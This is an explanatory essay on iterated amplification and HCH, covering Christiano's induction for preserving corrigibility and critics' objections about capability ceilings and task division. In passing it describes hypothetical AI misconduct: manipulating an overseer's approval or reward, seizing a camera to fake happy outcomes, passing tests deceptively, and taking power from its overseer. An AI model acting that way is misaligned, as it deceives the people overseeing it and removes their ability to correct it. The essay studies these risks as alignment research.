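# Objections that amplifying limited humans cannot yield safe superhuman reasoning

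## What amplification, distillation and HCH are

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. It was originated by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI when he published the main paper on it. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the new model helps the person with harder questions. The method is based on an idealised arrangement called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult unlimited copies of themselves. Much of the dispute over the method is about how much the group in HCH could work out and whether anyone should trust the result.

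### The limit on human supervision

Machine learning needs a training signal, some indication of which outputs are good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can supply it for Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for labelling images or driving. Neither can supply it for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform these tasks, or take in enough of them to tell whether an AI performed them well. A developer could wait for the outcome instead, but for a task like designing a city's transit system, each data point may take ten years.

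One fallback is to train a model to imitate people. It will mostly do what people would do, which is reassuring, but imitation alone gives no reason to expect anything better than human work. Another is to optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as user satisfaction. User satisfaction may track long-term benefit quite well until a powerful system starts maximising it, and then manipulating users can become the best strategy.

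Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the company's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. That person is the overseer, the human (with or without AI helpers) whose judgement supplies the training signal. Christiano proposed making the overseer stronger at the same pace as the model.

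### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano first needed an exact definition of what a person would conclude about a question if they could think about it for far longer than anyone has time to. An early attempt, which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, defined a person's "considered judgment" as the answer they would reach after a few days' work with all their normal tools and an oracle. The oracle instantly returns their considered judgment on any other question.

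In January 2016 he gave the idea a shorter form and its present name. Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on down an endless tree. As an equation:

HCH(Q) = the answer H gives to question Q when H may put any questions to HCH

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, which causes a problem if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. No one in the tree then makes any progress on the question, and the equation has many solutions, some of them bad. Hugh avoids this by asking only subquestions that are smaller than his own question in some definite sense, so that every branch ends in a question a person can answer alone.

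The tree's power depends heavily on what the copies may send each other. In weak HCH they exchange only questions and answers short enough for a person to read. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, points out that such a group could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are labels that stand for objects of any size. The person who receives a pointer can open the object, look at a small part, or pass the label on unopened. A book, for example, can be sent as its first few sentences plus a pointer to the rest. Pointers can also stand for other workers, so a worker can ask an earlier helper a follow-up question.

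Alex Zhu's 2018 *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also includes shared external memory in strong HCH. Zhu warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. The difference matters when asking, for example, how copies of someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory, with each person acting like an ant in a colony, though Zhu admits to being confused about the details.

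### A question divided into thirteen tasks

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.

Each of the three people below divides their question again. The one on usefulness asks whose needs each design serves, how many passengers it would carry, and how fast and reliable it would be. The one on cost asks about construction, maintenance, and non-financial harms such as damage to the landscape. The paper doesn't divide the question about risks, so suppose the third person asks about budget overruns, empty trains and accidents. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 human-sized tasks. At the 15 minutes per task that Ought uses in its discussion, the whole job takes three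 and a quarter hours of human work.

| Place in the tree | People | What each person sees | What each person does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | The main question and three short answers | The nine answers underneath, and how anyone reached them |
| Middle | 3 | One subquestion and the three answers to its parts | The other two branches, and the main question unless someone included it |
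| Bottom | 9 | One small question | Everything else |

Someone at the bottom may work out that construction would close a shopping street for two years. The person at the top learns this only if the person in the middle thought it worth mentioning. The person at the top also relies on three summaries to make the largest value judgements, such as how much extra risk a faster service is worth.

The bottom workers also need facts about the designs. In weak HCH the question has to include those facts, but in strong HCH it can include a pointer to a hundred-page design document, and the worker opens the two relevant pages.

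Ought notes that every worker can act sensibly based on what they see while the whole computation goes wrong and nobody can notice, a problem that grows with the tree. Ought suggests a command that turns the tree into an object workers can inspect, but a large tree is too big for one person to read, so workers would have to divide up the inspection as well.

### Iterated amplification as a recursion

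Nobody can assemble an endless tree of identical people who answer instantly. Iterated amplification tries to approximate one by training, using two operations. Amplification makes a more capable system by letting a human H use many copies of the current model A as helpers; the combined system is Amplify(H, A). Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce what that slow system does. Alternating them gives

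A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Early in training the model answers at random, so the human answers easy questions without its help. The model learns to copy those answers. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, which the model can now answer. The model learns the harder answers too, and the process repeats with still harder questions. The division of work need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

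The human H takes part in every round because no outside score exists for questions such as which transit system a city should build. The only standard for a good answer is in how the person chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, and the model has to learn that standard along with the skill. The method's closest relative, DeepMind's later Go program AlphaGo Zero, could rely on the rules of Go to determine who won. As Christiano describes in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, that program chose its moves by a 1,600-step search guided by a neural network, while training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better choices to learn from. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

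In practice, a model can do some of the human's work. Christiano and his co-authors trained a second model to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers, and used it to generate most of the training data. They kept collecting new human decisions because the helpers' answers change as the helpers improve. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, also allows a stand-in for the human in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate an amplified version of itself.

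This recursion produces the same kind of tree. Suppose that A[0] imitates one person answering alone, that each person uses three helpers, and that distillation loses nothing. Then A[1] gives the answer that 1 + 3 = 4 people would reach together, and A[2] gives the answer of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people, as in the transit tree. After n rounds the number of people is (3^(n+1) − 1)/2, which passes five billion at n = 20, although the real person in each round works with only three helpers. HCH is the limit as n grows without end.

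A real model can only approximate this. It has a fixed size and makes mistakes, and training does not build the tree into it. Christiano and colleagues say that the division into subquestions is used only during training, and that the finished model will generally reach its answers in some other way. They see this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than solving it in pieces. Zhu goes further, saying that no trained model in the process ever thinks like an HCH, and that the nearest thing to one is the temporary team during amplification. The model that imitates the thirteen-person tree therefore does not automatically inherit whatever makes the tree trustworthy.

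### What the critics doubt

Christiano hopes that a group whose members all try to help the user and keep the user in control will, as a whole, do the same. Critics reply with a dilemma. If the people in the tree keep to reasoning that they can follow and endorse, the group may run into a capability ceiling, a level of reasoning that no number of limited helpers can pass by dividing the work. If the group gets past that level, it may be because its members are manipulating symbols by rules whose overall purpose none of them understands. The group's power then comes from the program its members are jointly running, and their good intentions are no evidence about what that program does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more generally in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answers deal with one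 difficulty at a time in ways that seem to worsen others, and he sees no single set of choices under which the whole scheme works.

The dilemma holds only if there is no third option. Christiano needs there to be one, namely reasoning that is as strong as any other and that people can still understand, at least piece by piece. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he leaves open whether large enough teams can carry out every kind of reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding.

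Complexity theory gives one way to measure the group's strength. It sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n, such as sorting a list. PSPACE contains those it can solve with memory no greater than a fixed power of n, however long that takes. EXP contains those it can solve within 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial such as n² or n³. PSPACE includes everything in P, EXP includes everything in PSPACE, and EXP is strictly larger than P. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models the human as someone who can reliably solve the problems in P and nothing harder. A tree of such people is stronger, in this sense, than any of its members if it can solve problems outside P. Hubinger proved in 2020 that even weak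 HCH can do this if training produces a perfect model.

Distillation raises a separate doubt. Even if the tree were both strong and safe, people would use the trained model. Alignment here means that a system tries to do what its overseers want, whether or not it can, and each round of training might weaken it slightly. One such loss may be tolerable, but Zhu raises the case of a hundred in a row. Christiano answers that distillation should involve more than imitation. Each new model is weaker than the amplified team that trains it, so the team can randomly audit the model's reasons and penalise anything subversive. When Zhu wrote, Christiano's list of open problems still included whether audits can be thorough enough and the danger that training produces a subversive component the overseers miss.

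### How far anyone has tried it

The 2018 paper tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. The paper states that these results do not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

Progress on that question has been slow. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists iterated amplification among the techniques that have been proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Iterated amplification belongs to scalable oversight, the wider family of methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of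 a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

Some AI systems use parts of this method without a human. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company Deep Cogito says it trained language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters by iterated distillation and amplification, and within four months it had extended the approach to 671 billion. Amplification there means giving the model more computation, for instance to sample several answers and check them. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) come closer to the tree, with models that learn when to hand parts of a task to further model calls. No person coordinates the helpers in any of these systems, so their results are evidence that recursion is useful engineering, but little evidence about whether the process would preserve a human's judgement.

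## The case that a group of aligned helpers can stay aligned

Christiano doesn't deny that well-meaning people can jointly produce a result that none of them would want. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique, which includes Christiano's replies, starts from the same point and compares the group's members to someone who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding Chinese. An argument that amplification preserves alignment therefore needs another assumption, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano wanted to use. Christiano replied by explaining where he thinks misalignment comes from, and based an inductive argument on that explanation.

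### Misalignment needs a cause

Christiano thinks misalignment requires problematic optimisation, a search somewhere in the system for outcomes that its overseers did not choose and would reject, and that combining parts is not enough to produce it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave the example of an AI that training has left trying to make a camera show happy people. The AI does best by taking control of the camera and the light entering it. If people try to stop it, their actual welfare gives it no reason to let them.

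A model that is merely bad at its work differs from one that intends harm, because its mistakes aren't aimed at a goal. Christiano expects imperfect models to make plenty of mistakes, and he wants a system that can get a lot dumber without turning against its users. He offers iterated amplification only as protection against intentional harm, and a well-meaning system could still cause a catastrophe by mistake.

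Optimisation can enter an AI system at several points. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's numerical weights during training, is a search over possible weights. The trained network may carry out searches of its own, and developers often run a further search on top of it. A group of helpers can add another. Yudkowsky imagines a group that generates many candidate messages and keeps those that lead its members to report the highest approval. If that search is strong enough, it will find messages that manipulate the members, however honest they are.

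Christiano agrees that this would put him back where he started. He says amplification works only if the group can become more capable without running such a search. The thirteen people comparing transit systems illustrate this, since they get further than one person could and nobody selects messages for their effect on the reader. Christiano thinks the real disagreement is over whether all hard thinking can proceed this way. He proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then running the experiment.

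### The induction

In March 2017 Christiano stated the argument as a pair of conditional claims about "benign" agents, meaning roughly agents that are not optimising against the people they work for. In the notation for amplification and distillation, the whole argument is:

- Base case: A[0] is benign.
- Amplification: if A[n] is benign, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is benign, and more capable than A[n].
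- Distillation: if Amplify(H, A[n]) is benign, then A[n+1] is benign, and still more capable than A[n].

If all three hold, every model in the sequence is benign, however many rounds the developers run. Christiano adds two conditions for the models to keep becoming more capable. First, making a helper more capable must never make the team less capable. Second, for every level of capability below the maximum, there must be some agent below that level that amplification raises above it.

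The distillation step has two requirements of its own. The amplified team has to recognise when a model's action serves a harmful purpose, which Christiano calls informed oversight, and the model has to behave well on inputs unlike those in its training. Good average behaviour doesn't meet the second requirement. Christiano imagines a system that works well except that, in one decision out of every quadrillion, it starts killing people, a failure that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. When single decisions carry low stakes, developers can let errors happen and retrain the model on them, but here retraining after the first error would be too late. He considers adversarial training the most plausible remedy, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on them.

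Small error rates are also a problem. Christiano warned in 2017 that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure may grow exponentially from round to round. Suppose a helper goes wrong on one question in a million, a team puts questions to a thousand helpers, and one bad answer ruins the result. The team then goes wrong about one time in a thousand. If distillation copies that rate into the next model, the next team of a thousand goes wrong about 63% of the time.

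Amplification therefore has to make the system more reliable as well as more capable. One method is to put every question to three copies and take the majority answer. If the copies fail independently, an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion, and a team of a thousand such trios fails about three times in a billion. Copies of one model share weaknesses, though, so an input that fools one may fool all three. Christiano's separate proposal for that problem is to break dangerous inputs into harmless pieces.

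### Why the gap has to be small

In each round, a team built from the previous model oversees the training of the next one. The team is slower than the model it trains, but more capable. Christiano pointed out in 2017 that before anyone tries to make an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can make one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent raises ability more or less continuously, so the smartest aligned system available is always close in ability to the one in training. To deceive its overseer, a model would have to fool a team that reasons better than it does. Developers would only have to preserve alignment from one round to the next, which Christiano thinks is far more feasible than aligning a system that is already much more capable than they are.

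Training a single model that also helps to judge its own work would take fewer resources, but Christiano warned that the model could manipulate its reward, and that the manipulated reward would then encourage more manipulation. To avoid that, the human would have to judge some cases without the model's help, or consult an older version of it. Keeping improvement gradual is also harder with only one model.

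He cares about the cost because developers who ignore safety will not pay it, and in 2018 he thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. His 2017 estimate of the overhead adds the slowdown in training to the price of oversight:

overhead = training slowdown + (overseer calls per model call × cost of an overseer call relative to a model call)

If training slows by 10%, and once in every ten thousand calls developers consult an overseer that is a thousand times as expensive as the model, the total overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. He said he would be happy with that.

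The idea that each generation can supervise the next has spread beyond Christiano's method. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in 2025 that it could take developers safely to superintelligence, and he defends this position in the debate *Will we get alignment by default*. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that this is the main hope but expects the capability gap between generations to widen because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially. Whether they do depends on the measure. The length of the tasks that models can finish had been growing exponentially, while their ratings in head-to-head comparisons had been rising closer to linearly. Neither measure shows how hard it is for one generation to supervise the next.

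Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* comes closer to testing that. Claude agents tried to reduce deceptive behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and on average closed 85% of the gap between its score and a perfect one. Methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic then tried a weaker Claude model on alignment failures in stronger ones, because it may one day want Claude to align its own successors. These tests show that models can repair faults that a benchmark measures, but the overseer in Christiano's induction must also catch faults nobody has thought to measure, including any that the model hides.

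### Why the property to preserve is corrigibility

If "benign" meant sharing the overseer's values exactly, the induction would be very fragile. Each model would inherit its predecessor's small errors and might add more, and nothing would correct them. Christiano addressed this problem in *Corrigibility* (June 2017), where he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along.

Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly. A corrigible system helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct it if they didn't. It keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control of their resources. None of this requires a full account of human values, and an AI with such an account might not be corrigible. Christiano imagines an AI that effectively pursues a written definition of his long-term values. It would probably take power from him in the short term so that it could expand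 faster and keep him safer. If the definition was slightly wrong, he could no longer fix it.

A corrigible system that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. When it helps build a successor, it therefore tries to pass on the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted copy of them. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction because many starting points lead towards the same acceptable result. Values may drift a little when helpers combine into a team, but the team will keep trying to notice and correct the drift. Only an error large enough to destroy corrigibility breaks the induction, so Christiano can treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, without tracking every slight deviation.

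Christiano also expects models to learn corrigibility easily if they choose actions that the overseer would approve of now. Such a model doesn't need a deep theory of human preferences to predict that people dislike being lied to, or that someone who presses an off switch wants the machine to stop. He argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is much easier than inventing such a plan.

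It matters whether an AI seeks present or future approval, as Steven Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI that tries to maximise the approval it will receive later has a reason to brainwash the person who gives it. If the AI instead evaluates that plan by the person's present judgement, it would reject the plan, because the person doesn't currently want to be brainwashed. Byrnes compares this second AI to a man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values it. The man would love that person's praise but would hate to win it by a trick.

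Byrnes sees two difficulties in building such an AI. No one can inspect billions of plans, so the AI needs a learned model of the person, and that model's judgments may diverge from the person's. The model may also be unable to judge a plan in a field the person knows nothing about. Christiano addresses the second difficulty with amplification, which makes the approving overseer a person with a team of AI helpers. Byrnes thinks iterated amplification is far too weak to produce or control a superintelligence, and hopes to keep the approval idea without it. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, accepts that the basin exists but doubts that training on people's immediate preferences would lead a system into it.

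Jeremy Gillen raises a more basic objection to relying on the basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they need a theory of waves and materials to know whether the hull will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, AI developers will fix the faults that show up in tests, but the tests will stop being informative before the largest change in conditions, when the AI has run big research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

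A corrigible AI would report a fault it knew about. But people can have desires they don't discover until those desires become achievable, and Gillen thinks an AI could be in the same position, guessing about its future self much as its developers do. If so, the basin corrects only drift that somebody can detect. Gradual training might expose each fault while it is still mild, but Gillen doubts this too, because an AI able to do research could recognize tests and pass them. Christiano conceded part of the point in 2017, writing that corrigibility learned in training is no protection if the training itself fails on unusual inputs.

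### The dispute over the first model

The induction has to start from a model that is already benign, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can get one this way. In a 2017 exchange, Buck Shlegeris, later one of Christiano's co-authors, summarized Yudkowsky's objection as he understood it. Even if the first model is not very clever, the learning process that produces it has to be powerful. A process that can learn complicated human judgements must be able to search a vast range of internal programs, and the program it finds may have aims of its own. Yudkowsky cites natural selection as a precedent, because it produced human minds by accident.

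He went further in his 2018 critique, arguing that imitating a person exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Copying the style of the Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating him. An AI that could imitate even a person with an IQ of 90 for a day, well enough that thousands of copies still behaved sensibly inside a strange bureaucracy, would already be very powerful. If the method needs such an AI to start, developers will face the dangerous system before they have any trained helpers to supervise it.

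Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said his approach doesn't need it, because a crude imitation is enough if it isn't optimising for anything harmful. His first model would be subhuman, similar in kind to the AI of 2017. Critics who think such a model can't start the process should therefore be able to say what is wrong with it now, either that developers can't align existing systems or that those systems can't help with amplification. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which started out weak and became superhuman, though repeated amplification has no equivalent of the rules of Go to keep its goal fixed.

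Shlegeris, again speaking for Yudkowsky, replied that the networks of 2017 would help little with human tasks until researchers added features such as attention, memory and hierarchical planning, and that hidden optimisers would come with those features. Christiano thought existing models could probably do the easier kinds of amplification, such as breaking a question into pieces.

Language models now divide tasks and pass the parts to other copies, so the doubt about usefulness looks weaker than it did. The doubt about hidden aims is harder to dismiss, because a model that has done no serious harm may only lack the ability. Garriga-Alonso believes the base case is already met, and calls models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 good "to their core". Hubinger also considered the models of late 2025 quite well aligned, though he expects the problem to get substantially harder. He mainly worries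 that a misaligned model could align its successor to itself instead of to people. The chain that Christiano wants to use to pass on corrigibility would then pass on misalignment.

### What Christiano leaves unproven

Christiano has been open about how much of the argument is missing.

| Premise | His own assessment |
|---|---|
| People can divide hard thinking without adding problematic optimisation | An assumption, which he wants experiments to test |
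| The amplified team can tell when an action serves a harmful purpose | A hard problem; proof that it is impossible would largely convince him the approach is doomed |
| Training can make a model reliable on rare inputs | Equally hard and equally necessary; in 2017 he thought robustness was probably the largest technical uncertainty |
| Amplification and distillation both preserve the benign property | Nobody has formalised either claim, and a complete formalisation may be impossible |
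| Corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction | An informal argument; he gave roughly even odds that a clean concept of corrigibility exists which people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems |

In March 2017 he gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing benign agents as capable as the best that ordinary reinforcement learning could train. He later recalled that until the middle of that year he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, but that by early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental additions. He also said that in 2016 and 2017 he had only a vague idea of informed oversight and had not worked out which parts of it were hard.

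Christiano did not abandon the approach. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as relatively optimistic about it and says he expects its subproblems to matter even if the method isn't the answer. In 2021 he told AXRP that he was still "pretty interested" in a gradual inductive process in which AIs help people evaluate harder and harder answers. When a reader asked him, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*, he called it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but said it was still a research direction rather than a finished algorithm. By then he had proposed a successor called imitative generalisation, which rests on very similar assumptions. He said a successor was needed mainly because of limits on capability. He thought that models trained by iterated amplification cannot learn everything, and that their own ability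 limits how large a tree of questions they can usefully stand in for.

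## The objection that small steps by limited people hit a ceiling

Christiano worried about how much a trained model can learn from the tree. Yudkowsky doubts that the tree would produce much worth learning. Each person in it has only a short time to think, and Yudkowsky doesn't see how adding more people makes up for that.

### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation in one-day shifts

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that a group of this kind couldn't pass, and Yudkowsky answered with a problem in mathematics. The workers are copies of one agent, each running for a single day. The agent starts out knowing only arithmetic but is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. Together, the copies have to invent Hessian-free optimisation without blindly operating a smarter program.

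Hessian-free optimisation trains a neural network by approximating its error near the current weights as a quadratic bowl, whose shape depends on second derivatives, and moving the weights towards the bottom. It calculates how the slope changes along one direction at a time, so it never has to write out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

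Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimisation because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it. People can understand a second derivative as acceleration, and part of the method can be pictured too. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) compares the error to a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent bounces between the steep walls and barely advances along the gently sloping floor, while a method that allows for curvature takes long steps along it.

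That picture explains why curvature is worth measuring, but nobody could build the method from it. Martens found that existing versions didn't work on neural networks and had to change several parts, including how they used the training data. Each update runs an inner procedure, conjugate gradient, which may take hundreds of steps, and every step needs a calculation over many training examples. Martens kept the same sample of examples throughout each run, because the procedure depends on exact relationships between its successive directions, and changing the data destroys them. In a divided team, a worker asked to reduce the computation might sensibly use a small fresh sample for each step. The worker in charge of the procedure would see it fail without knowing why, and only someone who understood both parts could find the fault.

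Yudkowsky admitted in 2018 that the example was slightly obsolete. *Improving Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that people use the method less than ordinary gradient descent because each update takes much more computation. But his argument depends only on the method being hard to invent.

### Christiano's own version of the problem

Christiano had posed almost the same problem a year and a half earlier. In his essay *capability amplification* (October 2016), people who work for one day and have never learned any calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible to teach such a person relativity within a day. The theory would have to be split among many people, who together would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. "This sounds like a hard problem," he wrote. He thought the most interesting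 possible ceilings were concepts slightly too complicated for any one worker, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address them.

The essay also precisely defines a ceiling, which Christiano calls an obstruction. A policy is a rule for responding to inputs, and A⁺ is the best that people can build from many copies of policy A. Policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is itself reachable from A. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that amplifying a policy in the lower set never produces one as good as any policy in the upper set. Repeating the amplification doesn't help, because each round starts and ends in the lower set.

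Christiano gives one case in which an obstruction certainly exists. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function. You read them a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and they reply with a one or a zero. Their replies follow no pattern, and the only way to learn a reply is to ask for it. In one day, a copy of this person can hear 86,400 digits. The original person could reply to a string of 86,401 digits if given one more second, but no number of one-day copies could produce that reply, because the replies to shorter strings carry no information about it.

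A group of short-lived copies, however large, can therefore fall short of one long-lived original. Calculus may still be within the group's reach, because teachers can explain it in stages. Christiano also considered a more realistic obstacle, which is that learning what a particular person values might take more than a day with that person. He thought this obstacle was unimportant, because an agent that stayed under human control could learn the rest of the person's values later.

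### A Go player with no score

Yudkowsky has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the length of a working day. He imagines a Go player that, unlike AlphaGo, never receives the results of its games. The player is a network that runs repeatedly on its own internal state and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to produce directly the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. They then start the first network from that state, run it for another 200 steps, and train again.

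Each round saves time, but if the original network stops improving at some point, however long it runs, the trained copies can't pass that point either. Their only measure of whether they are playing better or worse is the evaluation the network settles on. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can succeed only if the thing being amplified could already become very smart given unlimited time.

Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person has only a short time.

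This is plausible for a person who lives long enough, and Yudkowsky partly accepts it. He believes a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. The claim is harder to extend to people who have only a day each. Someone who spends a year on calculus keeps what they learn, while a chain of one-day workers must write everything down, and each newcomer must absorb the notes before adding to them. A reader who commented on *capability amplification* was fairly optimistic that a human thinking for a long time could reach superhuman performance, but noted that Christiano needs the stronger claim that one particular way of organising the work can achieve the same result.

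Yudkowsky's two examples also differ in a way that helps Christiano. A group inventing a training method has an outside measure of success, because it can train a network and see whether the error falls faster. Christiano's fullest version of amplification lets workers run programs, so they could make this test. The Go argument applies more strongly to questions that no test can settle, such as which transit system to choose.

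The one-day limit is a choice. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, Christiano wanted short shifts because he couldn't collect enough training examples from people who each worked for a month. Real overseers could also already know calculus, or be a team of experts, and then the literal example would fail. But however capable the workers are and however long their shifts, some ideas will take longer than a shift to learn, and a superhuman reasoner would presumably need some of them.

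### The subproblem that doesn't divide

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how people work together. In 2022 he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone expected it to work better than the finite kind. He presented this as a one-sided statement of his intuitions, though he defended much of it at length in the following discussion.

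Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well. An assembly line is a good division of a production problem, and so is almost any competitive market with many interchangeable products. But no number of such examples answers his objection, because solving alignment this way requires people to keep dividing every subproblem until each piece is small enough for one worker. If a single necessary subproblem is too big for one worker, and people can't divide it without missing some crucial consideration, the whole attempt may fail.

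Wentworth expects a business owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than an owner who doesn't know the law working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He has seen the same advantage in product designers who can program over those who must explain what they want to an engineer. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve such problems, but he knows of no good general solution. He also cites Ought's relay trials, in which people took short turns at programming problems.

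An engineer in the same discussion explained why big technical projects are hard to divide. Ten people can design a better device than one, but in the engineer's experience they must constantly explain things to each other, until they understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappears when somebody realises the customer wanted something else. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never notice these connections. Martens's trouble with fresh samples is a similar case.

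Another participant objected that big groups achieve things that individuals can't. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, a company's sale price rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth replied that success often causes hiring, rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that a hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, but HCH requires them to succeed when each does only a small part.

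Wentworth's reasoning is valid, but his examples support its premise only weakly. People who divide a problem badly can try a different division, so a subproblem blocks the tree only if every possible division fails. A pair that writes a mediocre contract in a week hasn't shown that a thousand lawyers with unlimited time would do no better.

### What human organisations show

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in debates about AI safety, doubted that we can learn much about HCH from human organisations. He is sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth was too confident. In Dai's view, organisations fail largely because their members want different things, whereas copies of one person want the same things. Economists' models of why firms exist and where markets lose efficiency all assume conflicting interests. Without that assumption, most of the losses would disappear from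 the models, and it would be hard to explain why people form large hierarchical firms instead of working as independent contractors.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thinks a main obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, since people claim credit they haven't earned, but Wentworth thinks it is at least as much an information problem. For example, a producer can learn from a price how much others need a material, and would need to know that even if everyone had the same goal.

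A member of the team at Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, supported him with two stories. Early in the covid pandemic, this person and their housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, then switched to a tax. Each person did as they liked, estimated the risk in microcovids and paid the house $1 per microcovid. One microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They based the rate on how much each of them valued their own life and the harm they could expect from an infection. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest about their exposure, yet the tax removed most of the negotiating.

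At Lightcone, colleagues sometimes name a price for staying late, moving desks or changing a deadline. Although their goals were closely aligned, they couldn't see how much their requests would burden each other. The person who described this practice had made requests that seemed obviously right until a colleague asked for far more money than expected, which revealed a burden that only the colleague had known about.

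Dai didn't dispute any of this. He replied that conflicting interests make matters worse, because each side then has a reason to distort its price. He also argued that working out other people's costs may be slow and expensive for a real team, but HCH has an infinite supply of free labour. He asked why shared goals and unlimited labour together would not be enough.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were basically trying to help each other, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that even well-meaning people tend to play down evidence against their own answers, that copies of them would do the same, and that persuasive messages could spread up the tree whether or not they were true.

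The two stories support Wentworth's claim that information problems survive when people share a goal. They also support Dai, because both groups found a cheap solution. But neither story resembles the relativity textbook. A price passes on something that one person already knows, such as how much they would dislike working late. Nobody in the group writing the textbook understands relativity, so none of them could put a price on a misleading sentence.

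Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, added that copies have a practical advantage over employees. Developers can design an elaborate way of working once and use it for every copy, while a company must train each new person. Wentworth agreed that this could matter, and said that if so, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now. Shah expected a coalition of copies of himself to do much better than one Shah. Wentworth thought a small team of his own copies would also do far better than he does, but mainly because there would be few of them.

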